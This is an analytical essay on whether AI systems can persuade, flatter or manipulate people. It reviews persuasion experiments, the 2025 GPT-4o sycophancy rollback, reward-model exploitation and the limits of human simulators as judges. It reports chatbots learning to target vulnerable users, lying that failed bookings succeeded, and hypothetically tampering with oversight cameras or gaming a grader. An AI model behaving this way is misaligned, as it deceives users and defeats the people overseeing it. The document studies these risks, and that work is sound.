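Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, compared newer models with skilled human persuaders. They recruited 56 elite debaters, including four world champions, who chose the topics and spent about eight paid hours preparing. The debaters moved people by 8.3 points, and AI moved people by 4.6 points more than the debaters did. Professional canvassers did slightly worse than the debaters.

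The AI's advantage seems to come from the quantity of text it produced. Its replies averaged 294 words and began almost at once, while a debater took about a minute and a half to write 54 words. When the researchers held the AI to human speed and length, it did no better than debaters who had practised against it, and the number of checkable claims it made per conversation fell from about 37 to about 12. The AI was therefore persuading people much as a well-informed person would, only faster. Nothing in the results suggests that it had found an unusually powerful argument like the one in the genie's book.

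Most of the effect also wore off. In the 2025 experiments, between 36% and 42% of GPT-4o's effect remained after a month. The 2026 team contacted 2,782 people again after 5 to 10 months, mostly close to 10. Among them, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable.

If we judge by people's own later opinions, most of the original shift was a mistake. But people may have returned to their old opinions because they forgot good reasons for the new ones, and the follow-up can't distinguish this from correcting a mistake. A temporary shift can also be enough for a persuader who needs only one decision. In another of the 2026 experiments, people could give any part of a £1 bonus to a children's charity, and those who had talked to the AI gave nearly 15 pence more than those who had talked to a canvasser. About four and a half months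 later, neither kind of conversation had a detectable effect on a new donation, but the charity had already received the first donations.

### Changed opinions and changed values

People can change their opinions without changing their values, as when someone starts to support a new railway after learning that it will halve their journey to work. The political experiments measured only opinions. However, in the 2025 study, the model was most persuasive when told to offer facts and evidence, and telling it to recast the issue in terms of the listener's moral outlook worked worse than simply telling it to be persuasive. This suggests that the persuasion mostly changed people's beliefs about the facts.

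Few experiments have looked for changes in values. In *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values*, Teng, Zhong and colleagues (2026) asked 53 young adults to rate how immoral they found acts such as a manager promoting a relative who performs badly. Participants discussed four of the acts with a chatbot that tried to change their ratings. For four other acts, they talked with another chatbot about something unrelated. On a scale of 1 to 9, ratings of the acts they had judged harshly fell from 7.5 to 7.0 after the persuasive conversation and to 6.8 two weeks later. Ratings of the acts they had judged leniently rose from 3.2 to 4.4 and then to 4.7. Participants found the two chatbots equally likable and convincing, which suggests that they had not noticed the attempt to influence them.

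The title claims more than the experiment can establish. A participant might have judged the manager less harshly after thinking of an innocent explanation, which would be a change of belief. Participants' views on punishment changed little and inconsistently. The chatbot always pushed ratings towards the middle of the scale, where extreme ratings tend to drift anyway when people give them a second time. The comparison group's ratings started near the middle, so they wouldn't reveal such a drift. Teng and colleagues report that further analyses ruled it out, but a larger experiment with the direction of each push chosen at random would be more convincing.

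Rahman, Sadek and Desai (2026), in *Deflecting the Value Compass*, measured values more directly. They had 200 Americans write advice on three real dilemmas and fill in a standard questionnaire about their values after each. For the second dilemma, some participants talked with ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini for up to ten minutes, while others read a fixed AI-written text. The chatbots were instructed to help people think without recommending anything, but those who had chatted still gave more weight to personal goals, such as getting ahead, relative to their ties and duties to others. The difference was between 0.31 and 0.43 points on the questionnaire's scale, and it had almost vanished by the third dilemma, which everyone tackled without AI.

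Rahman and colleagues distinguish the values that are active while someone makes a decision, which vary with the situation, from a person's underlying priorities, which usually change over years. Their experiment detected a change only in the active values. Such a change could still matter to someone who makes an important choice during the conversation, but it is much smaller than the effect of the drug that leaves its user caring about nothing else.

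These two experiments had 253 participants in total, compared with nearly 84,000 in the two sets of political experiments. Neither involved a sustained effort to make people care about something new.

The evidence that people can corrupt one another's values on a large scale comes mainly from history, including Dai's examples of Nazism and cults. A cult may spend years working on its members, cutting them off from old friends and surrounding them with believers, which a fifteen-minute experiment can't reproduce. These cases are good evidence, but they are harder to interpret as evidence about arguments alone, because fear, ambition and loyalty also kept people in these movements. Some followers may have gone along without changing their values at all.

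### The case that people hold up well

The persuasion experiments give a good deal of support to trusting human judgment. The best debaters and the newest models shifted people's opinions by around a tenth of the scale, and most of that shift was gone within a year. The 2025 team rated 81% of the models' claims as accurate, and when the researchers told one model to make things up, it became no more persuasive. People who change their opinions on hearing true and relevant facts are using good judgment. The participants were also paid, and people outside the experiments may not sit through a long political conversation with a chatbot.

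These averages include some large changes. In the 2026 experiments, 48% of the people who initially opposed a policy supported it after talking to the AI, compared with 24% to 34% for the various groups of human persuaders.

The defence from accuracy is also weaker than it looks. Hackenburg and colleagues found in 2026 that people could barely tell true claims from false ones. The share of false claims in a conversation was almost unrelated to whether people felt their partner had lied (a correlation of 0.05), and false claims persuaded people about as well as true ones. So listeners got mostly accurate information because the models happened to supply it, and would have had little protection otherwise. The 2025 experiments give some reason to expect more persuasive systems to be less accurate. One version of GPT-4o made accurate claims 78% of the time under other instructions, but only 62%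 of the time when it was instructed to pack in information, which made it more persuasive.

The evidence strongly suggests that a short message cannot easily overturn an ordinary person's outlook. It is much less reassuring about a system that talks to the same person every day and gets better at persuading them.

### Training as a search for approval

The models in these experiments had instructions to persuade, but an AI system trained on human approval can learn to influence people without them. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that ChatGPT's training combines several scores, called reward signals, for qualities such as correctness, safety and whether users like the response. Each update makes high-scoring responses more likely. Over many updates, this amounts to a search for the ways of responding that score highest.

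Training can raise a system's scores by improving its responses or by making raters more likely to overrate them, and it reinforces both kinds of change equally. Suppose 100 of the system's responses contain a false reassurance, and raters notice it in 80. They mark those 80 down but like the other 20, because reassurance is pleasant. Training then makes the false reassurances that raters notice rarer and the ones they miss more common.

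A participant in the online dialogue *On the lethality of biased human reward ratings* says that training on human ratings selects for outputs that look good but are bad, which could gradually turn accidental misrepresentation into sophisticated deception. The same participant points out that ratings also reward much that really is good, so a system trained on them should learn some of that too. The other participant thinks ratings are often a poor guide to what people want, even when no AI system is exploiting them. Their example is a day at a theme park, where waiting in line might take up 95% of the time but only 30% of what the visitor remembers. A system that maximised ratings given afterwards would have little incentive to shorten the lines.

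The most familiar error of this kind is sycophancy, meaning flattery or agreement that the facts don't justify. A common explanation is that raters prefer responses that agree with them. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues, 2026) tested this in three large collections of human ratings. Raters chose the more agreeable of two responses more often than the less agreeable one, by 10.6 percentage points in one collection, 8.6 in another and 1.5 in the third. The preference was often strongest where agreement was appropriate, such as when the user had said something true.

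People's ratings are therefore a better guide than the simple explanation implies, though not in every case. When users made moral or interpersonal claims that the researchers' grading program classed as invalid, raters in one collection favoured the more agreeable response by 23.4 points, while those in another slightly favoured the less agreeable one. The researchers also note that even sound ratings might teach a system to agree with users who are wrong, because if most users in training are right, agreeing with them will usually earn a high score.

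The problem also has sources other than human raters. Bhattacharjee and colleagues trained a small model using another AI model as the grader. The trained model agreed inappropriately about 3 percentage points more often when the grader's instructions stressed qualities such as empathy and supportiveness than when they played those qualities down. Across 14 finished models, placing a profile of the user just before the question raised inappropriate agreement by 7 points.

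### The GPT-4o update that users liked

On April 25, 2025, OpenAI finished releasing an update to GPT-4o, the model that then powered ChatGPT. About 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week. The company began withdrawing the update three days later because it had made the model markedly sycophantic. Besides flattering people, the updated model validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

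OpenAI thought the problem came from a combination of changes that had each looked beneficial. One was a new reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. The company believed the changes had weakened its main reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check. In an earlier statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, it said it had focused too much on short-term feedback.

Before the release, the company's automated tests looked good, and the small group of users who tried the update seemed to like it. Some expert testers said the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but the company had no test for sycophancy and went ahead because of the users' response. It later called this the wrong decision.

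The episode is a fairly clear real-world case of an adversarial input to human judgment. Training favored responses that people, including users, approved of. Some of these won approval at first, but the company and many users rejected them on reflection. People caught the mistake within days, helped by users' complaints. However, the flattery was crude enough to notice, and everyone had received the same model, so people could compare what it had told them.

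### Simulated users with a known weakness

Both of those advantages disappeared in an earlier experiment. Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, trained small language models on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from users simulated by another language model. In one setting, users told a chatbot acting as a therapist about a temptation such as drug use. Some users were "gameable", meaning they gave good ratings to responses that encouraged the harmful behaviour.

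When all the users were gameable, the chatbot soon learned to encourage them, despite its earlier safety training. When the researchers made only 2% of users gameable, the chatbot learned to recognise them from clues in their descriptions and encouraged them, while giving the rest suitable advice. It could still do this when the descriptions no longer called the gameable users gullible. Standard tests for sycophancy and offensive language showed no difference between the chatbot before and after this training.

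The researchers tried to prevent this by having another AI model remove harmful conversations from the training data, which often helped. But in one setting, the chatbot booked travel and had learned to lie to customers that failed bookings had succeeded. When the harmful conversations were filtered out, it learned to talk customers out of booking instead.

Williams and colleagues wrote the weakness into their simulated users, so the experiment is no evidence that real people have it. But it does show that training can find and exploit a rare weakness, if one exists, without anyone intending it. Williams and colleagues argue that the results matter if even a small minority of real users give ratings like those of the vulnerable simulated users. They point to a parallel study by Wen and colleagues, in which training on human ratings led models to mislead real evaluators about answers to factual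 and coding questions.

The 2% result is a problem for any defence that relies on warnings from other people. The users who received good advice would have had no reason to suspect the chatbot and might have assured a worried friend that it was fine.

### Flattery and independent judgment

In *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) tested 11 models and found that they endorsed users' actions 49% more often than people did. The team also gave the models 2,000 posts from an online forum where members had judged the writer to be in the wrong. The models sided with the writer 51% of the time.

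In one of the team's experiments, 800 people discussed a conflict from their own lives with either a flattering or a non-flattering chatbot. Those who talked to the flattering chatbot rated themselves about 1 point more "in the right" on a 7-point scale and were about 10% less willing to apologise or make amends. They also trusted their chatbot more and rated its responses higher. In a related experiment with imagined conflicts, the same text had much the same effect whether participants believed a person or an AI had written it.

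It isn't clear how much of this difference was due to the flattery, because the other chatbot may have widened the gap by making people more critical of themselves. *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues, 2026) compared a flattering chatbot with one that took no side. Among 1,099 people who discussed a conflict once, those who talked to the flattering chatbot did not blame the other person more and were no worse at seeing that person's point of view. Cheng and colleagues used different measures, so these results don't contradict theirs, but they suggest caution about the size of the harm.

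The same team followed 1,364 people for three weeks. Flattery had no measurable effect on their intellectual humility, which is their readiness to accept that they might be wrong. But users of the flattering chatbot became slightly less satisfied with their social lives than users of the neutral one (5.51 against 5.70 out of 7), and their preference for advice from friends and family over advice from the AI weakened. This could matter more than any single bad judgment, because friends and family are often the ones who notice when someone's judgment has gone wrong. The evidence for growing dependence is still thin, though. *LLMs as Oracles* (2026) reports that people who used a flattering AI for three weeks asked it subjective personal questions increasingly often, but that the trend did not differ significantly from the trends among users of other versions.

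People vary in how much they like being flattered. Ibrahim and colleagues let 500 people try a flattering, a neutral and a challenging chatbot without telling them which was which, and 54.6% chose to continue with the flattering one. Those who did tended to say it understood them best, while those who chose the challenging one were more likely to say it gave the most objective advice. *User Detection and Response Patterns of Sycophantic Behavior in Conversational AI* (2026) reports that many ChatGPT users found its flattery irritating, though others described depending on it in a way they compared to addiction. Irritation protects people from a chatbot that flatters everyone, but a system that learned each user's tastes could flatter only those who enjoyed it.

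Ratings also depend on what people are asked to consider. In *LLMs as Oracles*, people who gave their immediate preference favoured a model's original responses over those of a retrained version. When the question also asked them to consider self-discovery, they chose the retrained version more often, though not reliably more than half the time. A designer can therefore get somewhat different ratings from the same people by asking a better question.

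## Whether an accurate model copies a person's resistance

An AI system that relies on a human model can go wrong because people misjudge something, as some raters misjudged flattery, or because the model mispredicts what people would say. For any input x, let H(x) be the score a person would give it and M(x) the score the model predicts. As before, S(x) is the score x gets from the standard. If all three use the same scale, the model's total error is the sum of two gaps:

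M(x) − S(x) = (M(x) − H(x)) + (H(x) − S(x))

The difference between M and H is the model's error, and the difference between H and S is the person's error. The table gives made-up scores for four plans on a scale from 0 to 10.

| Plan | Model (M) | Person (H) | Standard (S) | Model's error (M − H) | Person's error (H − S) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sound bridge repair | 7 | 7 | 7 | 0 | 0 |
| Garbled proposal | 9 | 3 | 2 | 6 | 1 |
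| Polished fraud | 9 | 8 | 2 | 1 | 6 |
| Well-known scam | 3 | 8 | 2 | −5 | 6 |

The model overrates the garbled proposal and the polished fraud by 7 points each. A more accurate model would reject the garbled proposal, because the person does, but would still approve of the fraud. Greater accuracy would make the model easier to cheat with the well-known scam, since the model may have learned about it from other people's warnings, while this person has never heard of it.

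The dilemma's fourth premise, that an accurate model shares the person's defences, is about the gap between M and H. Whether the premise is true depends on what "accurate" means.

### Accuracy on every input and accuracy on average

Suppose M and H never differ by more than ε on any input. Let a be the plan the model rates highest and b the plan the person would have rated highest. The model rates a at least as high as b, and each of its scores is within ε of the person's, so:

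H(a) ≥ M(a) − ε ≥ M(b) − ε ≥ H(b) − 2ε

The person would therefore score the model's choice, a, at most 2ε below their own favorite, b. For example, if ε is 0.2 and the person would score b at 8 and a at 7.6, the model could give both plans 7.8 and pick a, which the person scores 0.4 points lower. The gap can't be larger than that, however many plans the model searches.

A model this accurate copies the person's resistance, since it gives a low score to everything the person would. But its errors by the standard have a useful limit only if the person's do. If H is always within δ of S, then M is always within ε + δ of S, and the option the model scores highest is at most 2(ε + δ) worse by the standard than the best one available.

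High average accuracy does not provide this guarantee. Suppose M equals H on every input except one in a million, where M wrongly returns 10. Its average error is then at most 10 divided by a million, or 0.00001, which is 20,000 times smaller than that of a model that is off by 0.2 on every input. Yet a person who chooses the plan M scores highest can lose almost 10 points, because M may give its top score to a plan the person would score 0. With the model that is always off by 0.2, the person can lose at most 0.4 points.

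Whether this happens depends on how many inputs the system tries. If a fraction p of inputs are flawed, the chance that at least one of n random inputs is flawed is 1 − (1 − p)<sup>n</sup>. If one input in a million is flawed, that chance is about 0.1% for a thousand inputs and about 99.995% for ten million. The flawed input then wins unless some other input also scores 10. Better training might reduce the flaws to one in a billion, which would cut the risk for ten million inputs to about 1%, but trying ten billion would raise it back to about 99.995%. A search that uses the model's internal calculations, like the ones that fooled the digit network, could find a flaw after far fewer tries.

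Designers would therefore like to know ε, the largest difference on any input, but ordinary testing can't measure it. There may also be a limit on how small they can make it. *Large Language Models Do Not Simulate Human Psychology* (Schröder, Morgenroth and colleagues, 2025) cites a mathematical proof that finding a model that responds like people to all possible inputs, just by observing people, is computationally infeasible. The paper concludes that any existing model must fail on some inputs. The argument doesn't show that those failures are harmful, or that a search would find them easily.

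### The dispute over generated faces

Katja Grace suggests in *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case* (2022) that the difference between a person's values and a well-trained model of them may be too small to matter. She was answering the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky's argument that human value is fragile. Yudkowsky argued that if an AI system's goals left out just one thing people care about, such as not being bored, its ideal future might be a single perfect moment repeated forever.

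Grace replied that human faces are fragile in the same way, since a face without a nose doesn't look normal. Yet programs that learn from photographs include the nose. Grace showed eight computer-generated faces, not selected for quality, and all of them looked normal. A person writing down human values from memory might leave out boredom, just as a child drawing a face might leave out the nose, but a system that learns from large amounts of data makes much smaller mistakes. Grace also found it hard to think of a set of values very close to a person's that would still be disastrous.

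One critic answered that the picture a program rates as the most face-like possible would not look human. The program behind Grace's examples was trained as a pair of networks, a generator that makes pictures and a discriminator that scores how likely each picture is to be a real photograph. The generator only has to produce typical faces. A system that searches for the best plan uses a score, like the one the discriminator gives, and looks for the input that scores highest.

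Grace's defenders objected that nobody generates faces by searching for the picture a discriminator scores highest. Generators can also produce a most typical face, and it looks normal. The critics replied that this comparison doesn't fit planning, because someone who wants an excellent essay must be able to tell which essays are excellent, not just produce typical ones.

The critics seem right that a training method can produce convincing pictures even though its discriminator makes obvious errors on ordinary faces. *Examining Pathological Bias in a GAN Discriminator* (2024) reports that a discriminator gave lower "realness" scores to the faces of some racial groups, especially Black men, and scored men with long hair below men with short hair. A search for the highest score would therefore favour short hair, which has nothing to do with whether a face is real. The claims in the dispute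 about what the highest-scoring picture would look like were mostly predictions, and one critic admitted to not having tried the search.

One compromise is to let the score guide the generator while keeping its pictures close to typical ones. This works well for faces, because a good picture of a face is also a fairly typical one. But the best plan for curing a disease may be unlike any earlier plan, and a search that stays near familiar plans would miss it. To test this, one critic proposed training a generator on every kind of picture except faces, then using a separate program to steer it towards faces. The critic expected the results to look nightmarish.

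Faces are an easier case than plans for two other reasons. A bad face does no harm, so developers can find rare failures by accident and correct them, while one bad plan could do great harm. People are also excellent judges of faces, so the gap between H and S is close to zero, but they are worse judges of plans. Someone replying to Grace accepted that a model within ε of people's values everywhere would be fairly safe, but expected real models to be right in ordinary situations and badly wrong in a few. They gave the example of a system that tampers with the cameras people use to check on it, so that everything looks fine. People who saw only the camera pictures would approve, and an accurate model of them would predict that approval.

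Grace's comparison is good evidence that a trained model won't leave out a major human value entirely. It is much weaker evidence that the model's scores will stay accurate under a search, because normal faces test average accuracy, whether there are eight or eight thousand.

### Copying what people say

A model of a person can copy what they say, what they choose, or the process that produces both. Consider a smoker who tells a survey that they want to quit and buys a pack of cigarettes that evening. A model of what the smoker says predicts they will turn down a cigarette, while a model of their choices predicts they will take it. A model of the process, including the craving, the habit and the wish to quit, could predict both the survey answer and the purchase. It might also predict how the smoker would respond to a product no smoker has tried.

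Park, Zou and colleagues (2024) built models of people mainly from their reports about themselves in *AI Simulations Grounded in Rich Self-Reports Increase Accuracy and Reduce Distortion*. An AI interviewer spoke with 1,052 American adults for about two hours each, and they also answered surveys, played games for money and took part in five experiments. The researchers then gave a language model the material on one person at a time, without the answers they wanted it to predict, and told it to respond as that person would. The latest version of the work uses Claude Opus 5.5.

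Given a person's interview and survey answers, the model matched 72.8% of their other answers on the General Social Survey, a long-running American survey of attitudes. Always guessing the most common answer would have matched 59.3%. A smaller model trained on other participants' answers to the same questions matched 75.2%. The participants gave the same answer two weeks later only 79.5% of the time.

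An earlier version of these simulations became known for being 85% accurate. *Identity from the Outside* (2026) points out that this figure measured accuracy relative to how consistently people repeated their own answers, not the share of answers the model matched. By the same measure, the newer figures are about 92% and 95%. If someone answers a question differently after two weeks, there is no single H for the model to copy exactly, and it can at most predict how often they will give each answer.

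The simulations were much worse at predicting what people did with money at stake. In five games about sharing and trust, they were off by an average of 0.29 on a scale from 0 to 1. Guessing the group's average for everyone would have been off by 0.28, and participants' own choices two weeks later differed from their first ones by 0.21. Interviews and surveys didn't help: a simulation given only a person's age, sex, politics and similar details was off by 0.27. On average, the simulated players also stayed closer than real people to the choices that earn the most money.

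This matters for resistance, which shows up mainly in what people do. People may describe their principles honestly and still leave out how they behave when they can gain by ignoring them. A model built from such descriptions could overestimate people's self-control, or miss a kindness or stubbornness that they never thought to mention.

The five experiments tested whether the simulations responded to influence as people do. The typical effect on the simulations was 4.9 times as large as the effect on people, relative to how much answers varied from person to person. The ratio is so high partly because simulated people differ too little from one another, so it doesn't mean that the simulations are five times as easy to influence. In one experiment, however, the researchers' change had no detectable effect on people but shifted the simulations that had only basic personal details. The simulations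 with interviews showed no significant effect, so better information about each person seems to have restored some of the missing resistance.

### Copying what people choose

Binz, Akata and colleagues (2025), in *A foundation model to predict and capture human cognition*, instead trained Llama 3.1, an openly available language model, on about 10.7 million choices that 60,092 people had made in 160 psychology experiments. They tested the resulting model, Centaur, on participants it had not learned from. It predicted their choices better than specialised psychological models did in all but one of the experiments compared. Its average score corresponds to giving people's actual choices a probability of about 64%, compared with 57% for the specialised models.

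Centaur also handled changes to the experiments. Its training included a game about spaceships searching for treasure, and it predicted people's choices well when the same game was about magic carpets. It also did well when a game had three options instead of two, and it predicted answers to logic problems better than Llama did, although its training had included no experiments on logical reasoning. These results make it unlikely that Centaur had simply memorised particular experiments. But they are all averages, so they don't show how large its worst error could be.

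Centaur also had the advantage of seeing each person's earlier choices before predicting the next one. In *Not Yet AlphaFold for the Mind*, Namazova, Brondetta and colleagues (2025) use a game to illustrate the problem. One of two options pays out 80% of the time and the other 20%, until the odds suddenly reverse. A simple model that expects players to repeat their last choice will be right on most turns. It misses the turn when a player switches, but then sees the new choice and predicts correctly again. When the model plays on its own, it keeps choosing the same option even after the odds reverse.

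Namazova and colleagues found a milder version of this in Centaur. It predicted a player's choices in this game better than Llama did, though the player was a standard learning algorithm rather than a person. When Centaur played by itself, it adapted only weakly to the reversal, and in some runs it never switched. They also tested it on the Wisconsin Card Sorting Test, in which players must work out a hidden rule for sorting cards and notice when it changes. Centaur kept using old rules, and abandoned correct ones, substantially more often than people do.

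The evidence from a third game is mixed. People try uncertain options more when they have many turns left to use what they learn. Binz and colleagues reported that Centaur, playing alone, explored about as deliberately as people and scored about as well. Namazova and colleagues found that Centaur did not show the human pattern. The teams used different measures, so it isn't clear how serious the failure is.

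A model that can see what a person actually did before each prediction can look more resistant than it is. Suppose a model predicts each day whether a recovering drinker will drink, and can see what they did the day before. It will nearly always be right if it predicts that they will do the same again. If the drinker lapses once and then recovers, the model is wrong only on the day they start drinking and the day they stop. But a copy that acts on its own predictions might lapse once and never recover, because the model only repeats the previous day's behavior and has no ability to recover.

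### Copying how people decide

*Not Even Wrong* (2025) criticises Centaur more broadly, arguing that it models human behaviour but not cognition, because it proposes no mechanism for how people make choices. Namazova and colleagues reply in effect that a simulator doesn't need one. AlphaFold, an AI system that predicts the shapes of proteins, is very useful although it doesn't model how proteins physically fold.

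For ordinary inputs, that seems right. How the model works matters more when a search selects the inputs, because two processes can agree on every tested input and still disagree on one the search finds. A model that worked the way the person does would be more likely to respond as they would to an input new to both.

Some researchers have tried to write the process down. *Small Foundation Models of Human Cognition and Behaviour* (2026) describes GeCCo, a method in which a language model writes psychological theories as readable computer code. The resulting models predicted choices at least as well as Centaur. Binz and colleagues also used a language model to generate a theory of how people in an experiment chose between two products after seeing ratings from four experts. In that theory, people count the positive ratings and use the most reliable expert's rating to break ties. The researchers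 changed this to a weighted mixture of the two rules, which fitted people's choices about as well as Centaur did.

A designer can work out the weak point of a readable rule like this without running a search. Here, an attacker would try to control the most reliable expert's rating. But a good fit doesn't prove that people use the rule, and no one has written down comparable rules for how a person decides what kind of future would be good.

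### Moral judgments after a small change in wording

The experiments on Centaur were mostly about learning and simple decisions. Schröder and colleagues tested moral judgments, using 30 short descriptions of good and bad acts. Earlier research had found that a language model's ratings of such acts closely matched people's. Schröder and colleagues changed a few words or letters in each description to greatly alter its meaning. They then asked 374 Americans to rate either the original or the altered versions from −4 (extremely unethical) to 4 (extremely ethical), and had four language models rate both. The table shows average ratings by people and by GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model.

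| Act | Change | People's rating | GPT-4o-mini's rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| Closing a lift door before an elderly neighbour can get in | The neighbour becomes a mosquito | −2.36 to 1.22 | −3.47 to −3.28 |
| Campaigning to release wrongfully convicted prisoners | "Wrongfully" becomes "rightfully" | 2.60 to −1.35 | 3.86 to 3.81 |
| Cutting off a local elder's beard to shame him | "Shame" becomes "shave" | −2.94 to 0.48 | −3.90 to −3.82 |

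Centaur's ratings had a correlation of 0.99 with people's on the original descriptions, where 1 would be a perfect match in pattern, but only 0.61 on the altered ones. The changes moved people's ratings by an average of 2.20 points, Centaur's by 1.25 and GPT-4o-mini's by 0.42. Centaur did barely better than the version of Llama that had not been trained on psychology experiments.

Centaur would have seemed an almost perfect copy of average moral opinion if it had been tested only on the original descriptions. The researchers chose changes that they expected models to miss, so the altered descriptions are a mild kind of adversarial input. People noticed changes that the models often missed, so these models lacked a form of resistance that people have.

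The models are old by late-2026 standards, and newer ones may well account for the mosquito. That would be real progress, but the researchers devised these changes by hand. A model that passes 30 such tests could still fail on inputs that a computer finds by trying millions.

### What newer models get right

Later models learn from a wider range of data. *Small Foundation Models of Human Cognition and Behaviour* lists Be.FM, which also learns from the behavioural science literature; Socrates, which learns from large social surveys; and HumanLLM, which learns from social media.

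*A Foundation Model to Measure and Predict Human Behaviour* (Ye, Huo and colleagues, November 2026) introduced Chiron, a model trained and tested on 288,307 records of people's questionnaire answers, writing and other behaviour. Across 29 kinds of behaviour, Chiron was still wrong about individuals' responses roughly half the time. Its average accuracy was 50.4%, compared with 39.3% to 41.8% for leading general-purpose models. These percentages aren't comparable with those from Park's team, which used different questions.

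Chiron did much better on groups. In 15 experiments that Ye and colleagues had kept out of its training, it correctly predicted the direction of people's responses in 90.5% of comparisons. *Using AI to Simulate the Behaviour of European Populations* (2026) reports a similar result for a small model that can run on a laptop. That model got the direction of differences between groups right 84.3% of the time, slightly more often than Claude Opus 5 or Opus 5.5.

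A model can predict a group's behavior correctly and still be wrong about every person in it. If one of two users accepts a manipulative offer and the other refuses, a model that mixes them up still correctly predicts that half will accept. That is accurate enough for a poll, but not for predicting whether a particular user will resist, because the model is wrong about both users.

Rankings can also make a model look more accurate than it is. *BehaviorBench* (2026) scores each model by the share of other models it beats, averaged over many tasks. A model can therefore rank first while being far from human behavior, as long as the other models are further away.

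Some newer tests come closer to measuring robustness. Ye and colleagues found that irrelevant text and the order of the evidence affected Chiron's assessments of people's traits less than those of general-purpose models. A stricter test would search for the text that changes Chiron's assessment the most.

### Testing whether an attack transfers

Researchers can tell whether the model introduced an error or copied it from the person by searching for an input that fools the model and then showing it to the person. The model would give both the garbled proposal and the polished fraud a 9. The person would give the garbled proposal a 3, so the model is missing some of their resistance. Because they would give the fraud an 8, the model's high score there is a weakness copied from them.

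Experiments differ on whether attacks that work on a model also work on people. Pictures designed using robust image networks usually changed what people saw, and an adversary trained against an imitation of human players steered real players nearly as well as it steered the imitation. But ordinary image networks misclassify many pictures that people see correctly when they have time to look, and the altered moral descriptions misled only the models.

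An attack that fools a model of a person but not the person doesn't show that people are immune. Such attacks come from a search for the inputs the model scores highest, and a poor model gives high scores to many inputs that wouldn't fool the person. Suppose a search can reach 1,000 inputs that fool only the model and 10 that would fool the person too. If all of them get the same top score and the search picks one at random, it will pick one that fools both only about 1% of the time. If the designers then correct all but 10 of the errors that only the model makes, half of the successful attacks will also work on the person.

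Making a model more accurate can therefore make it a better tool for attacking people. In the experiment by Guo's team, retraining the model strengthened the attack on the monkey.

A person who agrees with the model may be right, so the transfer test also needs a standard for judging the person's answer, such as their verdict after a week with accurate information. For a persuasive text, researchers could also show other people a text of similar length and quality that had not been optimised by a search, to check that the search made a difference. If the optimised text might change people's values, researchers have good reason not to show it to anyone.

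Searching the model for adversarial inputs will also miss weaknesses that only the person has, such as falling for a well-known scam. To find those, researchers have to test the model on inputs that have fooled people. A model that resists these inputs copies the person less accurately, though its judgment is better than theirs.

### A perfect copy

Now suppose designers remove the model's own error, so that M equals H on every input. The copy would refuse heroin for the same reasons as the person. It would also want another dose after the first, scroll for longer than it meant to, and be convinced by the genie's book if it read it. Choosing the option the copy scores highest would lose nothing by the person's own scores, but the loss measured by the standard could be as large as that from the person's worst mistake. One participant in the dispute over faces expected that even a picture optimised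 to excite one particular person's face-detecting circuits would look monstrous.

The copy would be in a more dangerous position than the person, because an attacker could restore it to its original state after each attempt, and it would not remember the earlier ones. A person who has turned down nine suspicious offers will look harder at the tenth, and may also get annoyed, leave, or ask a friend.

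Suppose each new message has a one in 10,000 chance of persuading the person, and that the attempts are independent. An attacker who can try ten messages on the person has about a 0.1% chance of success. An attacker who can try 50,000 messages on fresh copies of an accurate model has a 99.3% chance of finding at least one that works. The person then receives only that message and can't tell from it that the attacker tested 50,000.

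Because people are inconsistent, a message that worked once may have worked by luck. The attacker can check this by giving the same message to 1,000 fresh copies and counting how many it persuades. Nobody can run that experiment on a living person, who can read a message for the first time only once. An attacker who can inspect the copy's internals can also calculate which changes would make a message more persuasive, as researchers do when they attack image networks.

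Even without a hostile attacker, an AI system runs the same search if it asks a fresh copy to score each of ten million plans and then carries out the highest-scoring one. The copy can't become suspicious after the first thousand strange plans, because it doesn't remember them. It also can't use the person's habit of avoiding things that seem dangerous, unless the designers let it refuse to evaluate an input.

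Defenders could use resets too. Before a person reads a message, their software could show it to one copy, keep it from another, and give both a simulated month to reflect. If the copies then differed greatly, the software could warn the person without exposing them to the message. However, the person could not tell from the difference whether the message had corrupted the first copy or taught it something true. An attacker who knew about the check could also search for messages whose effects take longer than a month to appear.

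## Using a human model as a judge or as a decision-maker

An AI system that decides what a copy of a person reads takes away much of the person's protection. If the system gives an accurate model of a careful reader the whole text of the genie's book to rate, the model predicts the enthusiasm of someone who has just finished it. Designers could instead let the copy decide what to read, by having the model predict what the reader would do if offered the book. The model would predict a refusal, and the system would leave the book closed.

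Designers can use a model of a person as a decision-maker or as a judge. A judge has to score whatever a search produces, so it loses the protection that people get from choosing what to consider. Whether an accurate model shares a person's defences therefore depends partly on which role its designers give it.

### Two children and a mother's rating

In 2022 the alignment researcher Alex Turner argued that designers should not build AI systems whose goal is to get a high rating. Turner imagines that a child has been goofing off at school and that his mother can choose what he will care about. She could make him care about working hard and behaving well, or only about doing what she would rate as working hard and behaving well.

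At first the two children behave alike. Then the second child learns that his mother has a crush on the gym teacher, which makes her slightly overrate plans that involve being near the teacher. He starts spending time around the teacher instead of working. Once he is far more intelligent than his mother, he works out exactly how she rates plans. He finds that if he writes a certain string of symbols on a blackboard and tilts his head, his model of her gives a rating of 10 million instead of the usual 8 or 9. The first child may be just as clever, but he has no use for the symbols because writing them isn't hard work.

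Turner also describes how the first child might think. The child's friends are talking about a video game before school, and he foresees that if he stays he will daydream about it in maths. He makes an excuse about a homework problem and walks away so that he can pay attention in class, without caring how anyone would rate the decision.

Turner objects to making the rating itself the goal, as when someone lives only to find the plan they would rate as the most fun. He accepts using a rating to get a fun day, as when someone thinks of five ways to spend the day with their brother and picks the one that sounds most fun. He also accepts that people may rate a system's behaviour during training, because a system trained with ratings may not end up with ratings as its goal.

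Turner thinks a clever enough system would fool the grader even if the task were planting flowers or moving a strawberry. If so, the difficulty doesn't come from the complexity of human values. He was about 95% confident that nobody would train a grader able to withstand a system of similar intelligence, and about 90% confident even if the grader were somewhat smarter than the system. Both figures are personal estimates without an experiment behind them.

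### The optimizer's curse

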